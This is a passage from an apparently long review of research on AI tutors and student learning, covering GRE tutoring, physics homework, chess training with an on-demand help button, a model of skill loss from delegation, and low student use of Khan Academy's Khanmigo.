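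Students with free access still used the book, reading for nearly six minutes before their first question and asking more questions as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as the chat opened. The gains seemed to go to students with less prior knowledge and to those who said they seldom procrastinated or didn't much mind being bored, although Fischer and colleagues treat these comparisons as suggestive. Both AI groups gained a similar amount of confidence, including the one that had not clearly learned more.

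*StudentBench*, a 2026 comparison of AI and human tutoring for the GRE, tested newer models on a much larger scale. Its 2,383 participants took a test, then spent an hour being tutored by an AI, being tutored by a human on a video call, or watching unrelated educational videos. They then took a second test without help. The 13 AI tutors were general-purpose models with two sets of fairly light instructions. On average, the AI groups gained 6.2 percentage points more than the video group, or roughly one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. They gained 0.6 points less than the human-tutored groups, a difference small enough to count as equivalent by the study's standard. The data could not establish equivalence for the verbal section alone.

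The study also measured engagement, defined as the number of chat messages a student sent. In 1,137 sessions on the math section, students who got faster replies sent more messages, those who sent more messages got more practice problems right, and those who got more practice problems right gained more on the test. The researchers found no such chain in the verbal section.

This supports the idea that a design can be both engaging and effective, at least for an hour of mathematics, but it does not show that the two usually go together. The links are only correlations, found by searching through hundreds of comparisons. Sending messages during one paid session is also different from coming back every day, which is what Duolingo counts.

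Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, matched the human tutors at about 7 cents a session, while the most expensive AI tutor cost over $21. A company that charges $10 a month can therefore afford an effective tutor. The company Handshake AI produced and funded *StudentBench*.

### Physics homework and self-regulation

AI help may also make students worse at managing their own studies, which an unaided test can miss. Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters*, looked for this effect in two five-week experiments at a high school in south-west China. They measured learning with the school's end-of-term physics exams and used questionnaires to measure self-regulation, which includes setting goals, checking progress and changing approach. The school bans smart devices in class, so pupils received the AI's feedback on paper.

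In the first experiment, pupils reported their homework mistakes, and two of the three groups got the same problems back two and seven days later. Both groups also received the workbook's answers, and one received AI-written hints with instructions to try those first. The third group got nothing back. The table shows the effects on the 121 pupils with complete data, in standard deviations relative to the third group.

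| Earlier physics marks | Exam, hints and answers | Exam, answers only | Self-regulation, hints and answers | Self-regulation, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | +0.11 | −0.04 | −0.48 | −0.97 |
| Middle third | +0.10 | −0.54 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| Bottom third | +0.67 | +0.74 | −0.31 | −0.19 |

Four of these effects are statistically significant: the weakest pupils' exam gain with hints, the middling pupils' exam loss with answers alone, and both falls in self-regulation among the strongest pupils. The middling pupils also did significantly better with hints than with answers alone, in line with the Turkish result.

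The other figures make it harder to credit or blame the AI. The weakest pupils gained about as much from printed answers, though that result just missed statistical significance. The repeated practice therefore probably helped them more than the hints did. The strongest pupils' self-regulation fell at least as much when the sheets contained no AI. They may have stopped planning their own revision once someone else did it for them.

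In the second experiment, with 266 pupils, one group could ask for whatever help they wanted, such as a hint, an explanation of a concept or more problems. In another group, pupils named the problem and the software chose the help. Among pupils with full control, the top third did better in the exam (by 0.38 standard deviations), with no significant change in their autonomy, a broader measure that includes self-regulation. The bottom third did no better in the exam and reported less autonomy (down 0.38). The group whose help the software chose showed no significant effects. Experiments in chess clubs later examined more closely what happens when learners decide how much help to take.

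These findings are tentative. Each cell in the first experiment's table compares groups of 10 to 17 pupils, and neither experiment found a significant effect on exam marks across all pupils. More than a quarter of the pupils who joined the second experiment did not provide complete data. Of the remaining pupils who could ask for help, only about half ever did. The questionnaires also rely on pupils' descriptions of their own habits, which may be inaccurate.

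### How much evidence there is

Good experiments on AI in schools are still rare. Stanford University's AI Hub for Education keeps a repository of research on the subject, which held 1,686 papers at the end of June 2026, according to Walker, Fesler and colleagues. The hub's November review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), found that only 52 of them, about 3%, could establish cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Five of the newly added studies of tools for students took place in American schools, where the earlier review had found none, and the reviewers warn against generalising from them.

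The March review by the AI Hub for Education had already noted that gains made with AI can weaken or disappear when students work without it. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that some uses of AI looked more promising than others in the November review, but that almost all came with caveats.

Summaries of the wider literature are far more positive but deserve less trust. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of 39 papers that each pool the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 reported that AI helps, but the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

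Recent experiments are somewhat more encouraging. In January 2026, the economist David Deming found only a few good studies, and they clearly showed that AI without guardrails harmed learning. By November, he had read more than 75 studies, most of them randomised trials, and saw "some cause for optimism" (Deming, 2026, *The education of an AI skeptic*).

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that their results need not conflict. Each test in the table was unaided.

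| Setting | Help on offer | Comparison group | Time of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish mathematics, GPT Base | Answers on request | Same problems with a textbook | Same session | 17% lower |
| Turkish mathematics, GPT Tutor | Hints | Same problems with a textbook | Same session | No difference |
| Berlin economics, free access | Explanations of a text | Same text without AI | Same session | 0.34 standard deviations higher |
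| GRE preparation | An hour's lesson with practice | Unrelated videos | Same session | 6.2 points higher |
| Chinese physics, both experiments | Hints, explanations or more problems | No extra help | End of term | No clear average effect |

Different control groups explain some of the contrast. The Turkish control group spent the practice period solving the same problems without AI. In *StudentBench*, the control group watched an hour of unrelated videos and no group practised alone, so some of the 6.2 points must come from spending an hour on GRE problems. GPT Base might also have looked helpful if it had been compared with pupils who watched a film.

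The task also matters, because a pupil with a problem to solve can skip the thinking, while a student who asks an AI to explain a page of economics still has to understand the explanation. The Berlin students had no exercise to hand over. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, undergraduates wrote an essay, and the gains lasted for those who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a similar split between two studies by one researcher. AI-powered mathematics practice may have helped struggling middle-school pupils, while an AI assistant lowered college students' engagement and grades.

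A small loss in each session could add up over a year, or pupils who do badly in an exam could learn to stop copying. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, found that Google's LearnLM helped pupils correct misconceptions as well as human tutors did, but it measured this immediately and recommends following pupils for several months. The physics experiments tested pupils after five weeks of AI help instead of straight after a session. They found little effect on average, but those pupils also used the AI much less intensively.

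Stakes may matter most. In Turkey the practice problems counted towards pupils' grades, so a copied answer could earn marks. In Berlin students earned €0.25 for each correct answer in the unaided test and nothing for their work with the tutor, so they had no reason to use it for anything but learning. Most homework resembles the Turkish practice sessions, except that nobody monitors which websites pupils open.

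*Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses records from ALEKS, a mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which are harder to give to one. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on the word problems fell by 31% among high-school pupils, 27% among college students and 9% among middle-school pupils, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. Even if a school buys a tutor that gives only hints, older pupils can still get the answer from a free chatbot in another window.

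## Chess clubs: students who could ask for help at any time

The Turkish experiment lasted only four sessions, so it couldn't show whether pupils rely on an AI more over time. Two of its researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, studied this over 12 weeks in chess clubs with Stefanos Poulidis of the business school INSEAD, and published the results in *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025). Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that chess suits a long study because it stays the same, whereas companies keep changing the models behind products like ChatGPT.

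### The same app with and without a button

All 216 participants had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger, according to *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, an academic's summary of the paper (Glessmer, 2026). Their coaches invited and reminded them to practise at home on a custom app. The researchers paid them $10 each, plus bonuses of up to $150.

Students played against a chess engine set to their level. In critical positions, the app told them that there was a best move but left them to find it. After they moved, it either confirmed their choice or showed what they had missed and why. All students received these automatic tips. According to Poulidis's page *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the researchers also gave a randomly chosen group a button that revealed the best move at any point, along with the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

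After 12 weeks, students without the button had improved by 64% and students with it by 30%, measured by their performance without AI. Students with the button therefore improved less than half as much and, if both groups started with the same score, finished about a fifth behind. Hamsa Bastani says the gap was still there in follow-up tests some weeks later.

In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis describes how the gap arose. Students with the button did better in training games at first because they could look up the best move. They asked for help about five times a game in the first week and about 11 times by the last week, or once every three to four moves. The students without the button kept improving and eventually played their training games as well as those with it.

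Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to games played, playing fewer games would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%. The other 19 points of the shortfall would then come from learning less in each game.

Asking for help did harm on positions that were hard but within the student's reach, where productive struggle helps most. It made little difference on positions that were trivial or out of reach. This finding is less certain than the main result because access to the help button was randomly assigned, but students chose when to press it.

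Poulidis and his co-authors blame the students' control over when they got help. But the button also gave the full answer, whereas the automatic tips never named the move in advance. A button that gave only a hint might have done much less harm. In Berlin, students who could question an AI tutor whenever they liked learned more than those who had only the textbook.

Glessmer notes that both groups, including the students with the button, improved more than club members outside the study, though members who didn't take part may have been less keen. The experiment had no randomly chosen group without AI, so it can't show that unlimited answers are worse than no AI at all. The study in Turkey did show this, with a 17% exam loss.

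### More reliance, less enjoyment

The chess experiment is the closest evidence for dependence so far, because the researchers tracked both reliance and unaided skill for months. The students' reliance more than doubled. Their unaided performance rose much more slowly than it could have, but because it still rose, they don't fully meet the definition of dependence.

The students also knew that the help was hurting them. "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on," one said in an interview. They still pressed the button in difficult positions, which comes close to compulsive use. When the researchers asked what kind of training students would prefer in future, 40% of those with the button chose no tips at all, making it the group's most popular choice. Glessmer interprets this as a wish to have the temptation removed.

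Beginners and advanced players both over-used the button, so skill at chess did not protect students. Motivation helped more, since students who already spent many hours a week on chess lost much less from having the button, though even they learned more without it. A school therefore can't assume that its strongest pupils will handle unrestricted AI well.

Many students said that pressing the button made training less rewarding and gave them less sense of accomplishment. They relied on the help more while enjoying training less, which matters to a company that wants people to return. Suppose a student plays ten games a week and asks for help five times in each. If she cuts back to eight games but asks 11 times in each, she plays 20% less while her requests rise from 50 to 88. Duolingo's staff, who track how often people return, might notice a problem, but a chatbot company that can show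 an advertisement with each answer would earn more from her.

Under a flat subscription, the help button could cost a company money by adding requests to answer and by making customers less satisfied and so harder to keep, which gives the company some reason to remove it. But paying customers may respond differently from the chess students, who had coaches reminding them to play and bonuses to earn. Someone choosing between two apps might also prefer the one with the button, because the harm takes weeks to appear.

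### Giving up sooner

People may start to rely on AI within minutes. In three experiments with 1,222 adults in total, Liu and colleagues gave people problems to solve and then removed the AI assistant. The first two experiments used fractions, and the third used reading comprehension. The researchers counted correct answers and how often people skipped a problem after the AI was gone. Wrong answers were not penalized, so the researchers treat a skip as a decision to give up.

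| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved, control group | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed people who were bad at fractions from the control group, but people in the AI group who were just as bad could stay in by copying answers. In the second experiment, the researchers instead excluded people based on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank by about two thirds, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

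So the evidence that people solve fewer problems after using AI is stronger than the evidence that they give up more often. Glessmer suggests that participants skipped problems because they earned about $3 however long they took. Someone who had been getting instant answers had little reason to start working out fractions by hand. This explanation fits the chess students less well, because they had chosen to train and could earn bonuses.

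Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. After a dozen problems that took seconds each, a minute of unaided work feels slow, so each request makes the next more tempting. That would fit the rise in requests in the chess clubs. But they tested people only right after the session, so they can't tell whether the effect lasts or builds up.

### The price of a request

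The chess students could press the button for free, but participants in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) had to pay for help with logic puzzles. They had to put six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with the option to buy help, then alone again. A control group never had help.

Students earned one point, worth 15 cents during the period with help, for each puzzle they solved. Each request for help revealed the position of one object and cost either 0.1 or 0.18 points. Knowing five positions was enough to work out the sixth, so buying a whole solution cost half the reward at the lower price and 90% of it at the higher price.

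People made 6.7 requests on average at the lower price and 3.3 at the higher one. The two groups had only 82 people in total, and the difference could be due to chance. When everyone worked alone again, all three groups were equally accurate. But people who had been offered help at the lower price took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 87 for those offered it at the higher price and 92 for the control group.

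The share of time people spent thinking before asking for help predicted how much their skill improved, but the number of requests they made did not. An extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the last round. People chose how long to think, so this is only a correlation, but it suggests that limiting the number of requests might achieve less than restricting when students can make them.

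Most AI tutors charge nothing for an extra question. Charging per question would discourage careless requests, but it would also give the company a reason to encourage more of them.

### Who asks for help

Comparing people who use AI in different ways can be misleading, because they chose how to use it. In the second fractions experiment, 37 people had access to the AI but said they didn't use it. They solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. If they really didn't use the AI, they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, although an easy test at the start had shown no significant difference. Similarly, the people who asked the AI for answers may have scored only 65% partly because they started out weaker or less motivated.

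This self-selection affects many studies of AI and learning. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who solved Connect Four and Othello puzzles with an AI and then played without it. Those who explained their thinking to the AI tended to play better alone afterwards, and those who asked it for the solution tended to play worse. Explaining may help people learn, or people who understand a puzzle may have more to explain.

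Self-selection can also make AI look better than it is. In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 people on an online chess platform. A 2024 version of the same research, *Who Benefits from AI?*, identifies the platform as Lichess, a free site where players can replay a finished game and have an AI assess every move. Stronger players asked for this feedback more often, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would overstate how much the feedback helped. Riedl and Bogert also found that players asked for feedback far more often after a success than after a failure, even though feedback on successes lowered later performance and feedback on failures raised it.

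Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, calls a wider version of the problem the "stock–formation gap". The stock is the skill people already have, and formation is developing new skill. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, mostly with skilled workers. The records show what people asked for and what they got, but not what they could do alone afterwards. Experiments measure what people can do alone, but with about a thousand people at most.

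Experiments also have a selection problem, because researchers can randomly assign a tutor's design but each learner still decides how much of the thinking to do. One student may passively click through hints while another carefully checks a full solution. Three of the experiments in Fan's review randomly varied the design, but none randomly varied how much thinking people did. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a population. Finding out would mean linking students' chatbot records, with their consent, to tests taken without AI. Such a study would probably need thousands of students, because the effects may be much smaller in ordinary use than in experiments.

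### How early gains can hide later losses

The model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* also shows how a learner's work can improve for a long time while her ability declines. It has four steps:

1. A learner does some tasks herself and hands the rest to an AI.
2. The tasks she does herself build her skill, and her skill fades when she hands tasks over.
3. She compares the results. If the AI's work is better than hers, she hands over more next time.
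4. She then practises less, so the AI's work looks better still by comparison, and she hands over even more.

If *θ* is her skill, *p* the share of tasks she hands over and *a* the AI's skill, all between 0 and 1, the equations are:

*dθ*/*dt* = *θ*(1 − *θ*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − *Δpθ*]

*dp*/*dt* = *κp*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

In the first bracket, she gains skill through practice and loses it through disuse, and *Δ* sets how fast she loses it. The second bracket compares her errors with the AI's, and *κ* sets how quickly she changes her habits.

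Suppose she starts with a skill of 0.4 and hands 30% of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.9. With *Δ* = 2 and *κ* = 3, the equations give the figures below. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the units of time are arbitrary.

| Time | Tasks handed over | Errors in her work, with AI | Errors of a learner without AI | Her own skill | Skill of a learner without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
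| 0 | 30% | 26 | 36 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 54% | 17 | 22 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 94% | 4 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 5 | over 99% | 1.1 | 4.2 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| 15 | nearly 100% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.93 |

The learner with the AI hands in better work until just after time 10, by which point she can do almost none of it alone. A teacher who looked only at her finished work would see no warning. Nobody in the model profits from her decline or intends it. It happens because she does whatever produces the best work today.

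With an AI whose skill is only 0.5, the same learner still ends up handing over everything if she starts at 30%, but if she starts at 20% she eventually stops using the AI and masters the subject. With the stronger AI, she becomes dependent from either starting point. Better AI therefore makes more learners dependent, and the harm stays hidden for longer.

The severity of the decline depends on the model's assumptions that skill fades towards zero without practice and that the learner never thinks about the future. If she also learns something from reading the AI's answers, her skill settles at a low level instead of disappearing. The chess students' growing reliance fits the model, but their unaided performance was higher after 12 weeks than at the start.

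### Delays, caps and prompts

If early habits matter this much, limits on help should do the most good when a learner is new to a subject. Some public standards, including England's, now require such limits, but researchers have tested few of them.

Hamsa Bastani recommends making students wait 30 seconds for a hint or capping the number of requests in a session. The chess experiment compared unlimited answers with none, so it tested neither idea and can't show how many answers a student can safely have. The Berlin experiment found no clear benefit from a delay, but it made students read for ten minutes before they could use a tutor, which is very different from making them wait 30 seconds for each hint. In Turkey, GPT Tutor asked pupils for their own work first, but it differed from GPT Base in too many other ways to show whether that request helped.

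In *HelpCoach*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the questions students ask. They wanted students to name the concept they were stuck on and the kind of help they needed, such as a hint, an example or a check of their work. In a first study, 44 students learning web programming used a chatbot, and some got a form or written feedback on every other question. Most of the questions students wrote by themselves were still vague, and some students found the extra steps annoying.

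The chatbot was part of the problem because, about two thirds of the time, it gave students more kinds of help than they had asked for. Jin and colleagues adjusted it to keep closer to the question. They also built HelpCoach, which asks students to revise a question only when it is vague and lets them skip the revision.

They then gave 40 students a short lesson in asking for help, and half of them also used HelpCoach while programming. On a six-question test straight afterwards, the HelpCoach group had gained 1.9 points and the others 1.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. A week later, the HelpCoach group still had a gain of 1.9 points while the others' had shrunk to 0.3. This difference was significant, but only 30 of the 40 students had come back. The habit of writing specific first drafts did not last as well. By their second task, 65% of the HelpCoach group's first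 drafts were specific, but a week later, without the tool, only 44% were, which was no longer clearly better than the others' 32%.

A company that adds limits like these risks losing customers to unrestricted chatbots. It could let learners set the limit themselves, for example by turning off the answer button before starting their homework. Some learners would probably use this option, since 40% of the chess students with the button said they would rather train with no tips. Turning the button off in advance would also spare them the effort of resisting temptation, which Fudenberg and Levine describe.

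## Khanmigo: a tutor that many students did not use

Students in the chess clubs kept pressing a button that showed them the best move. Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the American non-profit Khan Academy, is just as easy to reach, but it replies with questions and hints, and many students hardly use it. If other tutors built for teaching are like Khanmigo, their usual problem is that students use them too little, and people worried about addiction should focus on other products.

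OpenAI gave Khan Academy early access to GPT-4, and Khanmigo launched in March 2023. In a TED talk that year, Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, predicted "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen".

### Questions instead of answers

Khan Academy's website offers free videos and exercises, and Khanmigo is a chat window beside the exercise. Pupils can type a message or click a ready-made one, such as a request to check their answer. Khanmigo has access to the problem they are working on, and Khan Academy originally instructed it never to give the answer.

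*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) paraphrases some typical exchanges. One pupil had entered 48 in a problem about area. Khanmigo asked how they got that number, and the pupil said they had multiplied 6 by 8. Khanmigo replied that this was the area of a rectangle and asked what comes next for a triangle. Another pupil demanded the answer, arguing that there was no point in redoing a problem already marked wrong.

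### Who pays

Khan Academy took in $117.5 million in the year to June 2025, 77% of it from donations and 19% from fees for its services, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Khan Academy Inc*. School districts buy Khanmigo as part of an annual licence for each pupil. THE Journal's *Khan Academy Cuts District Price of Khanmigo AI Teaching Assistant* (2023) reported that Khan Academy cut the price from $60 to $35 in November 2023 as its computing costs fell. The Tennessee district that Oreopoulos and Low studied paid about $15. In Oklahoma, donors are covering most of the cost for 2026–27, so districts pay $2 or $5 per pupil, according to Khan Academy's *Oklahoma Districts Invited to Join a Reimagined, AI-Powered Learning Experience*. Teachers in the United States paid $4 a month for their version until a deal with Microsoft made it free (Technology Record's *Khan Academy and Microsoft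 to provide free AI teaching tool*).

Khan Academy therefore earns nothing extra when a pupil sends another message, and has to pay for the reply. It still needs people to use Khanmigo, because donors and districts may stop paying for a tutor that pupils ignore. In its annual report, Khan Academy counted 2 million Khanmigo users in the 2024–25 school year, including 770,000 pupils in American partner districts. But only about 15% of students with access engage with Khanmigo, according to Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open*.

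### Two years in Tennessee

The best evidence on Khanmigo comes from Oreopoulos and Low's randomised trial in 18 middle schools. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three grades. Pupils in those grades who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during their daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and, in 14 of the schools, other practice software. Pupils had to attend the sessions but didn't have to talk to Khanmigo.

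Oreopoulos and Low matched the second-year messages of 563 pupils to the exercises they were doing. Of these pupils, 96% tried Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages required little thought.

| What pupils sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
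| A click on a ready-made request | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies, such as "idk", and demands for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The bare answers may show that pupils were making little effort, but a tutor that keeps asking short questions will get many short answers even from pupils who are trying.

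Pupils assigned to Khan Academy gained about 0.06 standard deviations more per year than the others, and 0.08 more in the second year, enough to lift an average pupil to about the 53rd percentile. Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gains mainly to practice. Each hour on the site was associated with a gain of about 0.007 standard deviations. Earlier research on Khan Academy without AI had found gains per hour of 0.005 in the average classroom and nearly 0.009 in the most efficient ones. Among pupils using the site, those who mastered more skills gained more, but chatting more with Khanmigo was not associated with larger gains after accounting for the number of skills mastered. The study did not randomly assign how much pupils chatted, so Khanmigo may still have helped a little when they used it.

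In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan argues that the real result is 0.14, which he describes as the second-year gain of pupils who stayed in the remedial programme throughout. But Oreopoulos and Low calculated that figure by dividing the effect on everyone assigned to the programme (0.084) by the average share of the year that pupils spent in it (61%). They did not measure the pupils who stayed throughout separately. Their calculation assumes that the programme did nothing for pupils' scores after they left. If some of the benefit lasted, 0.14 is too high.

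### "A non-event"

Before the trial came out, Khan had already conceded that many students did not use Khanmigo. "For a lot of students, it was a non-event," he told the news site Chalkbeat in April 2026, in an interview republished as WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. He compared Khanmigo to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over, which most won't do. Kristen DiCerbo, the organisation's chief learning officer, added that students aren't good at asking questions.

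Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher at an Indiana school that adopted Khanmigo early, told Chalkbeat that her students found it frustrating because it made mistakes and wouldn't give them the answer. She has stopped using it in class. As far as she can tell, a few of her most advanced students use AI to learn new topics, and more students use it to find answers. The district's superintendent was happier with Khanmigo because students can get help at home from a tutor that won't do their homework.

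The mathematics educator and critic Meyer declared the idea of a chatbot tutor dead in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*. Meyer thinks it is wrong to blame students for asking poor questions, since children ask questions all the time and the chatbot may be bad at inviting or understanding them. Meyer also lists the subsidies behind Khanmigo, including a $2 million commitment from a foundation in Palm Beach County, and asks why such a valuable product needed them. The question is fair, but schools routinely rely on donors for things that work, so the subsidies alone are weak evidence against Khanmigo. The writer Audrey Watters complains in *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*, published in Second Breakfast, that Khan and the journalists who interview him seldom reflect on earlier failures.

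Khan rejects this reading in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*. He says he was talking about the first version, and that Khanmigo behaved like a human tutor for students who engaged with it. The Tennessee trial can't confirm or refute that last claim, because too few students engaged.

### The redesign

Khan Academy decided to rebuild the site in January 2025. It piloted the new version with about 5,100 students in five districts and promised it to all partner districts for summer 2026. Khanmigo now offers help during practice without waiting for students to ask, and prompts them to explain their answers.

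Khan Academy also relaxed its most famous rule, that Khanmigo only gives hints. The rule still applies before a pupil submits an answer, but after a wrong answer Khanmigo can be more direct and walk through the work, according to Khan Academy's *Built in the Open*. This seems sensible, since the pupil has already made an attempt, although a pupil could learn to type in any number to get the explanation.

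Making Khanmigo more visible may not be enough to get pupils to use it. In January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically shortly after each page loaded. Pupils did not become detectably more likely to send a message, so they had not simply overlooked the button.

For a smaller experiment in the same district, described in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built their own practice program. Its AI tutor appeared without being asked, and pupils had to get answers right before moving on. According to Chalkbeat, pupils with the AI worked more slowly but more accurately. On a test without AI a week later, they did slightly better than pupils who had practised without it, but the difference was only marginally significant.

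The redesign also rewards pupils with gems, weekly streaks and accessories for Khanmigo's character, and lets their classes compete. Khan Academy has adopted much of what Duolingo uses to bring people back, although it has no shareholders and earns nothing from additional minutes. Streaks and leaderboards are poor evidence that a company is putting profit before learning, because an organisation that only wants pupils to practise also has reason to use them.

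Khan Academy's priorities are clearer from what it chose to measure. In product tests from October 2025 to April 2026, it tracked how fast Khanmigo replied, how actively pupils were thinking, and whether they solved the next problem on the same skill without help. Giving Khanmigo a summary of each pupil's recent attempts raised success on that next problem by 3.4%. Offering a short review of earlier skills that a pupil hadn't mastered raised it by 2.7%. Another change halved how often Khanmigo gave the answer away.

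Success on the next problem is still a proxy metric, since a pupil who succeeds moments after getting help may have forgotten the method by the following week. But unlike Duolingo's "time spent learning well", it measures unaided performance, and it is available just as quickly. A for-profit company with similar exercises could already use it.

### Other tutors that students ignored

Pupils also neglect tutors made by other organisations. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials of an AI reading tutor with about 350 elementary pupils. Schools were supposed to give each pupil at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Some pupils worked alone, and others had a human helper who encouraged them but didn't teach reading.

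Students working alone used the tutor for an average of about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other. Helpers added one minute in the first district and about four in the second, and reading scores did not improve. The students who used the tutor tended to be stronger readers, so those who most needed practice got the least. "Having access to this AI tutor isn't the same as using it," Carly Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026).

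In most weeks, pupils didn't use the tutor at all. In the weeks when they did, they averaged 13 minutes in one district and 26 in the other. Young children don't set their own timetables, however, so some of the shortfall may have come from adults not holding the sessions rather than from children ignoring the tutor during them.

In *Not All Students Engage Alike*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 11,406 enrolments in 200 university classes at ten institutions, where students could choose whether to use an AI tutor built into their course software. About 61% of students tried it during the semester, and the median user had five conversations. The researchers had picked the institutions and classes with the highest adoption, so use elsewhere was probably lower.

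They classed about 10% of the conversations as shallow, with frequent copying and pasting and requests for answers. After a shallow conversation, a student's next one was also shallow 47% of the time. Students copied and pasted least in the conversations that clustered before exams, when a copied answer would be of little use to them.

The education entrepreneur Naim (2026), in *We built the AI study tool every parent wants*, describes similarly low use at Limud Naim, an Israeli tutoring marketplace. Only about 10% of students used its mathematics app, although it had more than 10,000 exercises with full solutions, game-like rewards and a free AI assistant. Human tutors then began assigning the exercises and checking them at the next lesson, and more than half of the students given assignments completed them.

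Naim sells human tutoring, as the article states, and this account favours that business. The two percentages also measure different things, since one is the share of all students who chose to open an app and the other is the share of students with assigned work who finished it. Still, progress bars and rewards didn't bring students in by themselves.

| Tutor | Students who ever used it | How much they used it |
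|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, Tennessee trial | 96% | Median pupil sent a message in 17% of sessions with a mistake |
| Reading tutor, after-school programme | 61% | About 2 minutes a week on average |
| Reading tutor, during school | 53% | About 5 minutes a week on average |
| University course tutor | 61% | Median user had 5 conversations in a semester |
| Limud Naim's app | About 10% | Most soon stopped |

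The reading tutor's figures are for pupils without a helper.

### Paying pupils to finish

To motivate pupils, the for-profit Alpha School makes software lessons central to the school day and rewards pupils for completing them, whereas the original Khanmigo relied on pupils to seek help. Naim calls Alpha School the national test case for AI-first education and says it is expanding into public schools in Texas and South Carolina.

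Rewards may well get pupils to finish more lessons. But they may also lead pupils to look for the quickest way to finish, as some Duolingo learners did when they collected points on easy material. High test scores at a school like this would not show that the rewards help pupils learn, because its families chose it and their children might have done well elsewhere. With the expansion into public schools, districts could run a fairer test by assigning places by lottery and assessing pupils some months after the rewards stop.

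### Do pupils avoid help, or get it elsewhere?

Perhaps most pupils don't want to stop and ask for help, whether from a person or a machine. If so, the typical pupil is in little danger of becoming addicted to an educational tutor, though a minority could still be at risk. In Chen and colleagues' data, more than half of all students had at most one conversation, but the busiest quarter of users had 19 or more. Nobody tested how well these frequent users could work alone.

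Alternatively, students may ignore Khanmigo because they can get the answer from a general chatbot. Low use would then not be reassuring, because students could be growing dependent on a different product. A company that built a better tutor would lose them to one that gave answers. Musall's impression of her students fits this explanation, but she is only one teacher. Chen and colleagues had no data on general chatbots, so they can't tell where the other 39% of students went for help.

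Access to other chatbots may well matter, since the Turkish pupils had no other chatbot and made plenty of use of the tutor that gave hints. But most of the Tennessee pupils' messages did not demand answers, though some pupils may have learned early on that asking was useless.

How much business a tutoring company loses by teaching well also depends on who is buying. A student who pays for a tutor can cancel it when it refuses to do the homework. Khanmigo's customers are mostly districts and donors, and Musall says that administrators at her school like it more than teachers do. These buyers may keep paying for a good tutor that students dislike, at least for a while.

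Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving one group of pupils a tutor that answers on request and another group a tutor that gives hints, with the same interface for both. Low use in both groups would suggest that pupils dislike asking for help, while much higher use in the first group would suggest that they want answers. Researchers could also block outside chatbots for half of each group. If pupils had been using those chatbots instead, use of the hint-giving tutor should rise. A test without AI at the end of term would show whether the extra use helped pupils learn.

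Such an experiment in schools would still not test what buyers choose. To find out whether good teaching loses customers, a company would have to sell both tutors at the same price and see which one students or their parents keep paying for.

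## ChatGPT and its rivals as tutors

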